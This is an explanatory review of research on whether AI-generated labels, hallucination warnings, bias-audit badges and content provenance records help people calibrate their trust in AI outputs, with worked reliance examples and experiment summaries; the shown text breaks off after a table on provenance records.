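# How AI labels, hallucination warnings and bias audits affect users' trust in AI outputs

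## When does a cue improve judgement, and when does it only raise trust?

Trustworthiness cues are information people use to judge how reliable or fair an AI system is. Examples include a label identifying a text as AI-written, a mark on a sentence that may be false, and a badge reporting that a company tested its product for unequal treatment. These cues matter because people often cannot check an AI system's output. Companies and regulators add them hoping that people will accept good output and reject bad output. Researchers in psychology, communication and human–computer interaction have tested whether this works for chatbots, AI-written news, AI images and decision systems such as hiring tools.

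Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice a landlord must give before raising the rent. The answer is fluent, gives a period of sixty days and cites a section of a housing statute. The tenant is not a lawyer and can't quickly check any of it. The answer is labelled "AI-generated", and the section number is highlighted in orange, with a note that it may be wrong. The page also has a "tested for bias" badge at the bottom.

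The label is a provenance disclosure, which is information on who or what made an output, with which model, and from what data. Machine-written text can still be true. The orange mark is a hallucination label, which warns users about possible hallucinations, the plausible statements that language models sometimes produce but that are false or unsupported by their source. The warning is based on a factuality score, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true from signs such as inconsistency between repeated answers. Do and Geyer (2025) chose orange for their label in *Hide or Highlight* after an interviewee said that people associate the colour with something being wrong. The badge refers to a bias audit, which tests whether a system's results or errors differ between groups of people. A chatbot could pass one while giving tenants of every group the same wrong notice period.

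### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most of the vocabulary used here is older than chatbots and comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed that research, and later work still builds on it. The review includes cases of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

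Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, the act of accepting an output or acting on it. The two usually rise and fall together, but Lee and See list workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of using the system as factors that can make them diverge. A tenant with a letter due tonight may think poorly of the chatbot and copy its figure of sixty days anyway. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim, in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

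Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance. Both often stem from a mismatch between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness, meaning its real ability to serve that person. Lee and See use "calibration" for how closely the two match. They add two properties that matter a great deal for cues. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability, so it is poor when someone trusts a mediocre system almost as much as a very good one. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right part of a system at the right time. For example, someone might sensibly trust a chatbot on the wording of a letter but not on section numbers. "Calibrated trust" is best taken to include all three properties, so that trust is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not, rather than just about right on average.

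### How people get from a cue to a judgement

Nobody can observe an AI system's trustworthiness directly, so users infer it from cues, much as people judge whether a stranger is extraverted from talkativeness and colourful clothes. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) draws on psychological research into such personality judgements. In its model, the accuracy of the user's inference depends on four conditions. The cue must be relevant, meaning that it is associated with trustworthiness. It must be available to the user, which facts about training data often are not. The user must detect it, which is unlikely if it sits behind a faint link. The user must also interpret it correctly and give it the right weight.

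A cue helps only if it varies with real quality, the user notices it, and the user reads it correctly. Whether it varies with quality depends on what the user is comparing. Schlicker and colleagues point out that an end user has to decide both whether a system is trustworthy in general and whether a particular output is one of, say, the 5% that are wrong. The "tested for bias" badge might help the tenant choose between two chatbots, but it cannot help the tenant separate one chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, however honestly the audit was done, because it looks the same under every answer. An "AI-generated" label has the same limit on a page where everything carries it. In a news feed that mixes human and machine writing, the label does vary, and its value depends on whether the machine-written items are less accurate. Of the tenant's three cues, only the orange mark can differ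 from one claim to the next within a single answer.

Trustworthiness also depends on the user. Schlicker and colleagues describe two people, one with light skin and one with dark skin, who each want a skin-cancer classifier to be right 90% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin, it meets only the first person's standard. Information about equal treatment can show this difference, which an overall accuracy figure would hide.

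Badges and certificates raise a further problem, since they reach the user second-hand. A developer tests the system, a certifier examines it partly using material the developer supplies, and an employer buys it before the end user sees a logo. Schlicker and colleagues call such signs secondary cues. They save effort, and most people could not evaluate the technical documentation themselves. But each party judges by its own standards. A certifier may take "fair" to mean identical treatment while the user takes it to mean something else, and neither can tell from the badge that they disagree. Some secondary cues leave out inconvenient measures, and a few are fraudulent. Schlicker and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example.

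How a person interprets a cue depends heavily on how much thought they give it. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) draw on persuasion research to distinguish systematic processing, in which a person examines the information and reasons about it, from heuristic processing, in which a person applies a rule of thumb triggered by a cue. People who lack the ability or motivation for systematic processing tend to fall back on heuristics, and a tired tenant who knows no housing law lacks both. A certificate may trigger the authority heuristic (experts approved it, so it is good). Some people hold a machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more reliable than humans. Studies have also repeatedly found that explanations of an AI system's output can produce overtrust. Liao and Sundar suggest this reflects an "explainability heuristic", in which people apparently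 take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. AI novices seem especially prone to this, so a cue that helps experts can harm them.

Relying on a rule of thumb can be sensible, such as deferring to an established certifier's seal if such certifiers do turn down bad systems. Liao and Sundar call a cue "warranted" when its maker uses it truthfully, when it reflects something real about the system, and when it leads the intended users to well-calibrated trust. The tenant's badge could meet the first two conditions and fail the third, if tenants take "tested for bias" to mean that someone has checked the legal advice. To deter false cues, Liao and Sundar propose that the industry favour ones that are expensive to produce. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where a signal stays reliable if weaker animals cannot produce it. Showing an accuracy figure takes little time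 or money, while certification by an established review board takes more of both. They concede that favouring expensive cues could squeeze out small firms.

Not all researchers agree that "calibrated trust" is the right goal. Schlicker and colleagues find that the term has at least three meanings, and prefer to ask how accurately people assess trustworthiness. They also distinguish accurate assessments from justified ones. A tenant who weighs every visible cue sensibly can still believe a false answer if the one cue that would have exposed it is missing. It would be unfair to call that tenant badly calibrated, and it is up to whoever designs the screen to fix the problem.

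### One hundred answers

To see how raising trust differs from improving judgement, suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. A user who sees no cue accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. This user makes 74 correct decisions, accepting 72 right answers and rejecting 2 wrong ones.

Now add a cue. A reassuring one, perhaps a handsome seal, lifts both acceptance rates to 95%. A frightening one, perhaps a blunt warning on every answer, cuts both to 60%. An informative one leaves acceptance of right answers at 90% and cuts acceptance of wrong answers to 40%. The last column of the table gives discrimination, the acceptance rate for correct outputs minus the acceptance rate for incorrect ones. (The word has nothing to do here with unfair treatment.)

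| Cue | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct decisions | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 | 0 points |
| Reassuring | 76 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 0 points |
| Frightening | 48 | 12 | 60 | 56 | 0 points |
| Informative | 72 | 8 | 80 | 84 | 50 points |

Only the informative cue helps users tell right answers from wrong ones, but it lowers total acceptance from 90 to 80. A company that tracked only how readily users accept its answers, or how much they report trusting them, would therefore probably drop it and choose the reassuring cue.

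Counting correct decisions is not quite enough to show whether a cue improves judgement. The reassuring cue raises the count from 74 to 77 while discrimination stays at zero. If a share *p* of the answers is right and the user accepts the same share *a* of right and wrong answers, the share of correct decisions is (1 − *p*) + *a*(2*p* − 1). With *p* at 0.8, each ten-point rise in acceptance adds six correct decisions per hundred. Schoeffer, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, made the general point that when people cannot tell good recommendations from bad, following more of them still raises expected accuracy. The gain comes from the system's accuracy, and it becomes a loss when fewer than half of the answers are right. If only 40 of the 100 answers were right, the user without a cue would make 42 correct decisions, the reassured user 41 and the frightened user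 48.

Schoeffer and colleagues stress that two cues can reach the same accuracy by changing acceptance in opposite directions. For example, a weakly informative mark might leave acceptance of right answers at 90% and lower acceptance of wrong ones to 75%. That would yield 77 correct decisions, the same as the seal. But the seal made people accept more answers, while the mark would make them accept fewer, and only the mark would still be useful if the chatbot got worse.

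The same authors use the term "complementarity" for cases where a person's involvement makes the final decisions better than the system's output alone. Here, someone who accepts every output scores 80, so complementarity requires a higher score. A user who cannot tell correct outputs from incorrect ones never achieves this, whatever their level of trust, but the user with the informative cue scores 84.

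Matching the overall acceptance rate to the system's accuracy does not help either. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) uses an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy as one criterion for excessive reliance. By that criterion, the user without a cue, who accepts 90% of answers from a system that is 80% accurate, relies on it too much. But if this user cut back to 80% at random, the number of correct decisions would fall from 74 to 68 out of 100. The user lacks resolution and specificity in Lee and See's sense, and changing the average acceptance rate does not supply them.

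Appropriate reliance is usually defined as accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this definition leads to contradictory diagnoses. The user without a cue scores 74 and would score 80 by accepting everything, which suggests underreliance. Yet 18 of this user's 26 mistakes came from accepting wrong answers, which is overreliance under the definition. The paper instead compares the user with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and splits the shortfall into the loss from accepting too much or too little overall and the loss from accepting the wrong items.

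In a simplified version of their method, suppose the informative cue is an orange mark on 12 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones. Someone who rejects every marked answer makes the 84 correct decisions in the table. Someone who overlooks the marks and accepts 90% of the answers makes 74. An ideal user who also had to accept 90 answers would reject ten of the marked ones and make 82 correct decisions on average. So of the ten correct decisions lost, two are lost by accepting too many answers and eight by choosing poorly which ones to reject. Advice to trust AI less would address the two lost by accepting too many. If the marks were not on the screen, the user would have no way to tell which answers were more likely to be wrong, and would need better information.

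Guo and colleagues also want errors weighted by the harm they cause, which can change the ranking of the cues. Suppose acting on a wrong answer is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, which is plausible if the first means losing a dispute with the landlord and the second means phoning an advice line. The total harm is then 98 units without a cue, 99 with the reassuring cue, 92 with the frightening one and 48 with the informative one. The frightening cue, by far the worst on a simple count of errors, does slightly better than no cue. Blanket caution can therefore be worth having where errors are dangerous enough, though it still results in nearly twice as much harm as the informative cue.

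### What experiments measure

Most experiments on reliance are based on research on human advice, in which a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and then decides. In the sequential version, participants answer alone, see the AI system's advice, and answer again. In the concurrent version, they receive the advice together with the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Of these, 20 used the sequential design and 4 used the concurrent one, as some papers used both. Researchers can compare the two answers in the sequential design to see what the advice changed. But Schoeffer and colleagues object that people may cling to their first answer, and that in many real settings nobody decides alone beforehand. The tenant, for example, had no opinion on notice periods before the chatbot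 gave one.

Questionnaires are the easiest measure and the least informative for this purpose. Schlicker and colleagues criticise a widely used scale by Jian and colleagues for mixing trust ("I can trust the system") with perceived trustworthiness ("The system has integrity") and familiarity. Even a scale without this problem records an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A trusting disposition also may not mean carelessness. Lee and See report an older experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, under one condition, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught 18.7%.

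Some studies' designs made it impossible to measure calibration. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light labels, and trust rose with the level on the label. Pfeuffer chose fictional products to isolate perception, and the results establish that people understood the labels. But because the products did not exist, there was no actual trustworthiness to compare people's trust against.

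Behavioural measures come closer. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the AI system's advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the system's answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct, so the reassuring cue would score highly on both. Final accuracy, which 16 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review reported, has the weakness described above.

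A more careful pair of measures uses only cases where the person and the system first disagree and one of them is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes. A person who starts out wrong can switch to the correct advice or keep the wrong answer, and a person who starts out right can keep the right answer or switch to the wrong advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who starts out wrong switches. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who starts out right holds firm. Suppose that in 30 cases the person is wrong and the advice right, and the person switches in 18. In another 10, the person is right and the advice wrong, and the person holds firm in 4. The scores are 0.6 and 0.4, but the person shows no ability to tell good advice from bad, because they followed correct and wrong advice equally often, 60% of the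 time. The two scores must add up to more than 1 to indicate any such ability.

The simplest test of a cue doesn't require people to give a first answer. The experimenter shows them outputs already known to be right or wrong, with and without the cue, and compares how often they accept each kind. Surprisingly few studies of cues in everyday products can do this, and chatbots make it harder. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note that a chatbot's answer may be partly correct, that a user may keep one sentence and discard the next, and that influence builds up over many turns with no single moment of acceptance. They propose measuring how much of the chatbot's text users keep in their own work, planting errors, and recording whether users check answers by tracking which sources they click on and what follow-up questions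 they ask.

Checking should be considered separately, because a cue may work by prompting people to look something up without changing their first impression. The orange mark on the section number has worked if it leads the tenant to open the statute, even when the number turns out to be correct. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that heavy reliance with little checking may be a sign of overreliance even when the usual measures show no problem. But checking takes time, so more of it is not always better, and a warning that leads people to check every answer equally does no more to help them locate errors than the frightening cue did.

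## Does an "AI-generated" label help people tell true content from false?

An "AI-generated" label shows where content came from, so it helps people tell true from false only as far as origin predicts truth. Suppose a news feed holds 50 posts by people and 50 by AI, and a reader believes every unlabelled post and no labelled one. If 80% of each kind is true, the reader accepts 40 of the 80 true posts and 10 of the 20 false ones. That makes 50 correct decisions, compared with 80 for believing everything. No response to the label can help here, because AI posts are as likely to be true as human ones. If a second feed has the same mix of posts, but 90% of the human posts and 60% of the AI posts are true, the label is informative, and the reader accepts 45 of the 75 true posts (60%) and 5 of the 25 false ones (20%). But the reader still makes only 65 correct decisions, compared with 75 for believing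 everything, because most of the rejected posts are true. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, rejecting all labelled posts is better than believing them only when more than half are false. A milder response, such as checking the labelled posts first, would work better in the second feed.

### How far trust falls

Many experiments on "AI-generated" labels vary only the label, not the truth of the text, so they measure changes in trust but not whether that trust matches the text's accuracy.

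*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has one of the strongest samples, 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited at random by postal address. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, it ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". Those readers rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. They were also slightly less interested in learning more about the policy. The label did not change their support for the policy or their general concern about misinformation online.

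Labels had just as little effect on policy views in an American experiment. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 people read a message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers attributed them to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert, or to nobody. Reading a message moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The label made no significant difference to that shift, to ratings of accuracy or to willingness to share, although 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it. Compared with no label, the 95% confidence interval for the AI label's effect runs from a loss of 1.73 points to a gain of 1.96. The experiment could therefore have missed a small effect, but the label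 probably removed no more than a fifth of the message's influence. Gallegos and colleagues suspect that logical, evidence-based text persuades people whatever its source, and that an AI label might weaken a more personal message more. The word "expert" may also have softened the label's effect.

An AI label sometimes lowers trust in the publisher but not in the text. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon (2023) showed 1,483 Americans real AI-written articles about the film "Barbie", a BRICS summit or the investigation of Hunter Biden, under the name of an invented news organisation. A label disclosing the use of AI lowered trust in that organisation from 5.9 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, but ratings of the article's accuracy and fairness barely changed. Trust fell most among people who trusted the news to begin with and who knew how journalists work. The label did not change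 trust in the organisation among people who had no trust in the news.

Readers of working newsrooms reacted more strongly. *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, from Trusting News, a project that advises newsrooms, describes how ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland put disclosures on real stories and invited readers to a survey. Of those who answered, 42% said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said more likely. These figures need caution because respondents chose to take part, 80% of them had a degree, and they estimated their own change in trust with no comparison group. Trusting News also ran controlled tests with Benjamin Toff on a broader American sample and found only small falls in trust. Disclosing that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents slightly lowered trust in the organisation.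 The fall was not statistically significant for AI-drafted stories and AI summaries, and there was almost none for translation. If readers had been judging these uses by the risk of error, disclosing drafting should have lowered trust more than disclosing transcription, though differences this small may be noise.

People who admit to using AI in their own work seem to lose more trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with over 5,000 participants, and trust fell in each one. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that AI had helped with grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to evaluators' doubts that using AI is a legitimate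 way to do the job. Those doubts aren't obviously a mistake, since a student can object to a machine-assisted grade without believing that the grade is wrong. A drop in trust in a person is therefore weak evidence of how well people calibrate their trust in the work.

### True and false content side by side

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed 4,976 people in the United States and Britain true and false headlines, some written by people and some by AI. The "AI-generated" label lowered perceived accuracy and willingness to share for every kind of headline, including true ones written by people. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

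*Visible sources and invisible risks* (Lin and Zhang, *Journal of Science Communication*, 2026) found that an AI label made accurate posts less credible and false posts more credible. In this Chinese experiment, 433 people rated eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four were based on rumours that experts had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.209 points on a five-point scale. It raised the credibility of false posts by roughly 0.7 points, if the coefficient of −0.922 that Lin and Zhang report for false posts is the interaction term, as the size of their test statistic suggests.

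Lin and Zhang propose that readers associate machines with objectivity, which helps a false claim that looks factual, and also with coldness, which hurts a careful explanation. They add that Chinese audiences are unusually favourable to AI. Alternatively, the label may simply have made people less sure of their first impression, which would pull ratings towards the middle of the scale. Lin and Zhang had selected accurate posts that a test group rated above 3.5 and false ones rated between 1.5 and 2.5, and the label moved both towards the middle. The experiment used only eight posts on two topics, too few to settle which explanation is right, and no other experiment described here found the same pattern. Among participants with more negative attitudes to AI, the label lowered ratings of accurate posts more, while the gain for false posts shrank on one topic but did not disappear.

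*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test of labels on images. Its 1,354 participants, half from the United States and half from the European Union, each saw 24 social media posts and answered yes or no when asked if they believed each claim. Six posts covered each combination of a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-made image. The control group saw no labels. A second group saw the label "AI-Generated" on every AI-made image. For the last group, a third of the posts were mislabelled, with some AI-made images left unlabelled and some photographs labelled as AI-generated. The table compares the two labelled groups with the control group.

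| Image and claim | Change in belief when labels were in use |
|---|---|
| AI-made image, false claim | Fell |
| AI-made image, true claim | Fell |
| Human-made image, false claim | Rose |
| Human-made image, true claim | No significant change |

The gain in the first row was modest. Participants rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. To weigh this against the losses, Höltervennhoff and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true from false from a general tendency to answer "true" or "false". Its measure of ability is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of true claims a person believes, *F* is the share of false claims they believe, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who believes both equally often scores zero. The average was 0.47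 without labels and 0.41 with them, a tiny drop that is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). The gap between the percentages of true and false claims that people believed fell from roughly 17 points to 15. The stronger finding is that labels brought no improvement, even though 58% of those who saw them felt that the labels had influenced their decisions.

The pattern is consistent with people treating a label as a sign that a claim is false and a missing label as a sign that it is true. That rule could not have worked here, because exactly half of the claims with AI images were true. Fact-checking sites had too few true posts with AI images, so the researchers took AI images from false posts and rewrote the captions to make them true. In a feed where realistic AI images mostly accompany false claims, the same rule would help people catch more falsehoods than it did here and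 lead them to doubt fewer true claims.

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels help people tell sound reasoning from flawed, which can serve as a proxy for telling true content from false. In the study, 505 people rated the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalisation. All the comments came from people using AI assistance, regardless of label. Fallacious comments averaged 2.40 on a five-point scale with no label and 2.53 with an AI label, so the AI label did not make readers any better at spotting bad arguments. A "written by human" label made them worse at it, raising the average for fallacious comments to 3.35 while leaving ratings of sound comments about the same. People who saw that label, or one crediting a human with AI assistance, also spent about three minutes less on the task.

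### What happens to content without a label

Once some items carry a label, people also judge the unlabeled ones differently. In one version of this, which psychologists call the implied truth effect, a platform marks some stories as disputed and readers give more credit to the unmarked ones, as if they had passed a check. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) note in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* that research on fact-check warnings has found that the effect persists even when participants hear how the marking works.

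AI labels invite the same inference about unlabelled posts, with less justification, because only the content's origin has been checked. The third row of the table is the clearest evidence. People became more likely to believe a genuine photograph with a false caption, an old and common form of misinformation, when labels appeared on other posts. Unlabelled AI images also become more believable. Participants in the group with labelling errors kept relying on the labels, and they rejected fewer false claims with AI images than participants who saw every AI image labelled.

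The effect may not extend to text, since Altay and Gilardi found no spillover from labelled to unlabelled headlines. Lin and Zhang could not test for spillover because every participant saw a mix of labelled and unlabelled posts. Part of the gap they found between labelled and unlabelled accurate posts could therefore come from a boost to the unlabelled ones. An experiment by Jakesch and colleagues makes this more plausible, because attributing an Airbnb host's profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

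Readers have little chance of correcting a missing or mistaken label themselves. Mitrevska and colleagues recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people looking at real and AI-made faces, with correct labels, wrong labels or none. The measured brain responses did not differ between real and AI-made faces. In Akpinar, Avula and colleagues' *LLM or Human?* (2026), 69 readers trained in machine learning could not reliably tell human-written research abstracts from AI-written ones, though they were confident that they could. Their beliefs about whether a human or an AI had written an abstract still affected how they rated it.

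### Wording, human review and placement

A label can describe how content was made or warn that it may mislead. Wittenberg and colleagues tested both kinds on misleading posts, and both reduced belief. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews that work, reports that labels mentioning only AI origin did little to discourage people from engaging with the posts, and that labels mentioning harm were better suited to that purpose. Because all the posts in the experiment were misleading, it could not show how either kind of label affects true ones. A warning of harm also requires someone to judge the content first, which is a different task from recording its origin and takes more work. Lin and Zhang suggest pairing the AI label with a notice that nobody has independently verified the information, but they have not tested this.

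Longer labels do not reliably work better than short ones. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 60 pupils at a high school in Henan, China, as they viewed AI-made news images and replies from social media bots. One group saw no labels. For the images, a second group saw "Image is AI-generated", and a third saw a longer label explaining that the AI had learned from many images and asking readers to be careful. The pupils looked at the short label for longer than at the long one. The short label reduced trust in the news posts, and the long one reduced willingness to share them. When the short label identified a bot as an "AI social bot", however, pupils trusted it more and were keener to interact with it. A label can therefore lower trust in one type of content and raise it in another, although this finding rests on 54 usable questionnaires.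 Half of the news posts were fake, but pupils rated their trust only after seeing all six, so the results cannot show whether either label helped them spot the fakes.

In one of the Trusting News experiments, American news readers' confidence in the news organisation rose as the label added more details: how the newsroom had used AI, that a human had reviewed the result, and why the newsroom had used AI. Confidence was still highest with no label or with a label stating that no AI was involved.

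Altay and Gilardi found that people distrust headlines labelled "AI-generated" because they take the label to mean that AI wrote everything without supervision. If they are right about the cause, mentioning human review should help. But Schilke and Reimann found that trust still fell when disclosures said that a human had reviewed the output, or that AI had only proofread it. The two findings are compatible if such wording reduces the loss of trust without eliminating it. They also concern different judgements, one about whether a headline is accurate and the other about whether a person did the job properly.

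A better argument for describing the human role is that it may be related to quality. Akpinar and colleagues compared three versions of the same abstracts: the authors' original, one an AI model wrote from the full paper, and the original after the model edited it. Readers rated the edited versions highest and the fully AI-written ones lowest. A label reading "AI was used" would apply to both the highest-rated and the lowest-rated versions.

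In Toff and Simon's experiment, the label reduced trust in the outlet mainly when the article had no list of sources. Adding a list restored trust, which helps publishers whose articles are accurate. It might also restore trust in inaccurate articles, which the experiment did not include.

All of this assumes that people see the label. In a second Trusting News experiment, more than 80% of participants noticed a disclosure in the sidebar or at the bottom of the article. Only 44% noticed one that appeared when they hovered over an icon, and only 26% did for translated stories. Trusting News suggests that a disclosure readers have to click on might be a "happy medium", available to those who want it and less likely to alarm the rest. But most people would miss such a label, so it would do little for calibration. Conspicuous labels, meanwhile, can distract people. Mitrevska and colleagues found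 that labels led people to make more and shorter fixations without looking for longer overall, so the label took some of their attention from the face.

### Disclosure as honesty

If labels lower trust in true content and barely help people reject false content, they need a different justification. Trusting News argues that journalists should disclose AI use regardless, because transparency is part of their professional ethics and readers do not want to be tricked. In an earlier Trusting News survey, 94% of respondents wanted disclosure, as did more than 80% of participants in Toff and Simon's experiment, whether or not they had just seen a label. Some people have reasons unrelated to accuracy. One of Toff and Simon's participants wanted outlets to "pay actual human beings for the work". Readers who object to AI journalism on those grounds can act on their objection only if the outlet discloses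 its AI use, and their loss of trust is a legitimate result of the label.

One objection to disclosure is that it penalises honest people, since someone who hides their use of AI avoids the loss of trust unless found out. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by a third party reduces trust more than disclosure does. This gives people some reason to disclose, but whether it is enough depends on the risk of being caught. If disclosure reduces trust by *D* and exposure reduces it by *E*, a person who cares only about trust will disclose when the chance of exposure is greater than *D*/*E*. For example, if disclosure reduces trust by 20 and exposure by 30, hiding preserves more trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. The chance may be far lower where even specialist readers cannot recognise AI text. Publishers also have a reason to hide their use of AI, since several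 studies cited in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) found that engagement can decline when content carries an AI label.

The penalty may shrink as people get used to AI. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, half of the British participants first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. The label lowered perceived accuracy by only about 0.08 points in that group, compared with about 0.24 in the other half. In the newsroom survey, people who used AI at least weekly were more favourable to the disclosures. But Schilke and Reimann found that the penalty persisted among people who used AI often and knew it well, and a University of Arizona article about their research leaves open whether it will fade.

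An "AI-generated" label helps readers judge truth only if AI-generated items are false more often than others, and voluntary labelling can weaken that link. Careful newsrooms will label the AI-assisted stories they have checked, while people who spread fabrications have good reason not to label theirs. Labelled items could then be more accurate than much of the unlabelled material, and readers who treat the label as a warning would doubt the more accurate items. Mandatory labelling avoids this only if someone can detect AI-generated items that lack a label, or if information about origin travels with the file, as signed origin records allow.

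## Does it help to know which model made an output, and from what data?

An "AI-generated" label gives a single fact about where an output came from. Designers can add detail by attaching a signed history to the file, naming the model and its developer, or describing the model's training data. Each file has its own signed history, so the history can differ between a genuine photograph and a doctored one in the same feed. A model's name and training data are the same for every answer it gives, so, like a "tested for bias" badge, they can help users choose a system but not judge which of its answers to trust.

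### How content credentials work

The best-known standard for signed histories comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. C2PA calls these records "content credentials". A journalist might, for example, photograph a flood with a camera that supports the standard.

1. The camera writes a manifest, a block of statements about the device, the time and perhaps the place.
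2. It calculates a hash, a short code derived from the image's bits, and adds it to the manifest. Changing any bit that the hash covers produces a different code, so the hash ties the manifest to this image.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key. A certificate links the key to its owner.
4. If the journalist crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a second signed manifest describing the edit.
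5. A reader's software recalculates the hash, checks the signatures and certificates, and shows the result, often as a small icon that opens the history.

In its guidance for designers, C2PA aims to help viewers understand a file's origin "and decide how much to trust it".

A valid record shows which key signed the manifest and that the manifest has not been altered since. It does not show that the manifest's statements are true (*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, 2026). Even a truthful manifest describes the file, not the event it shows. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) makes this point about staged or invented scenes, and it also applies to captions. An old flood photograph keeps its valid record when someone reposts it as today's news, although a reader who opens the record may notice the date.

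An image can fail a provenance check because someone doctored it, but also for innocent reasons. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an image from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, though the file had not changed. The paper also reports that approved checking tools could disagree about the same file, and that some tools accepted signatures whose certificates the issuer had withdrawn. It advises against relying on the standard yet for journalism or legal evidence.

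A missing record proves very little, because many platforms strip this information when someone uploads a file, according to Adobe Research (2026). Adobe Research is developing invisible watermarks and image fingerprints that can reconnect a picture with its history. Even when a record survives, readers may not see it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) shows one AI-made image, with credentials attached, on five platforms. LinkedIn displayed the credentials icon automatically, while Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube displayed a label after the person posting chose to add one.

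### How people read the records

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment, had 595 people in the United States and Britain rate nine posts in an imitation Twitter feed, first without provenance records and then with records modelled on the C2PA standard. Four posts came with a false claim. Two of these were composites of several pictures, and their records showed the originals. The other two were genuine but misdescribed, such as a real photograph of a meteor that seemed to be falling into a volcano.

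About half of the participants saw only normal records. The rest saw some records marked "incomplete", which in the standard means that an edit went unrecorded, or "invalid", which means that someone tampered with the record. The researchers deliberately left these terms unexplained. The table shows how much agreement with each claim changed, on a five-point scale, once the records appeared. The last column is the change for true claims minus the change for false ones, so a positive figure means that people got better at telling them apart.

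| Record | True claims | False claims | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, in a feed with only normal records | +0.02 | −0.35 | +0.37 |
| Normal, in a feed with mixed records | +0.20 | −0.25 | +0.45 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 | +0.41 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 | −0.67 |

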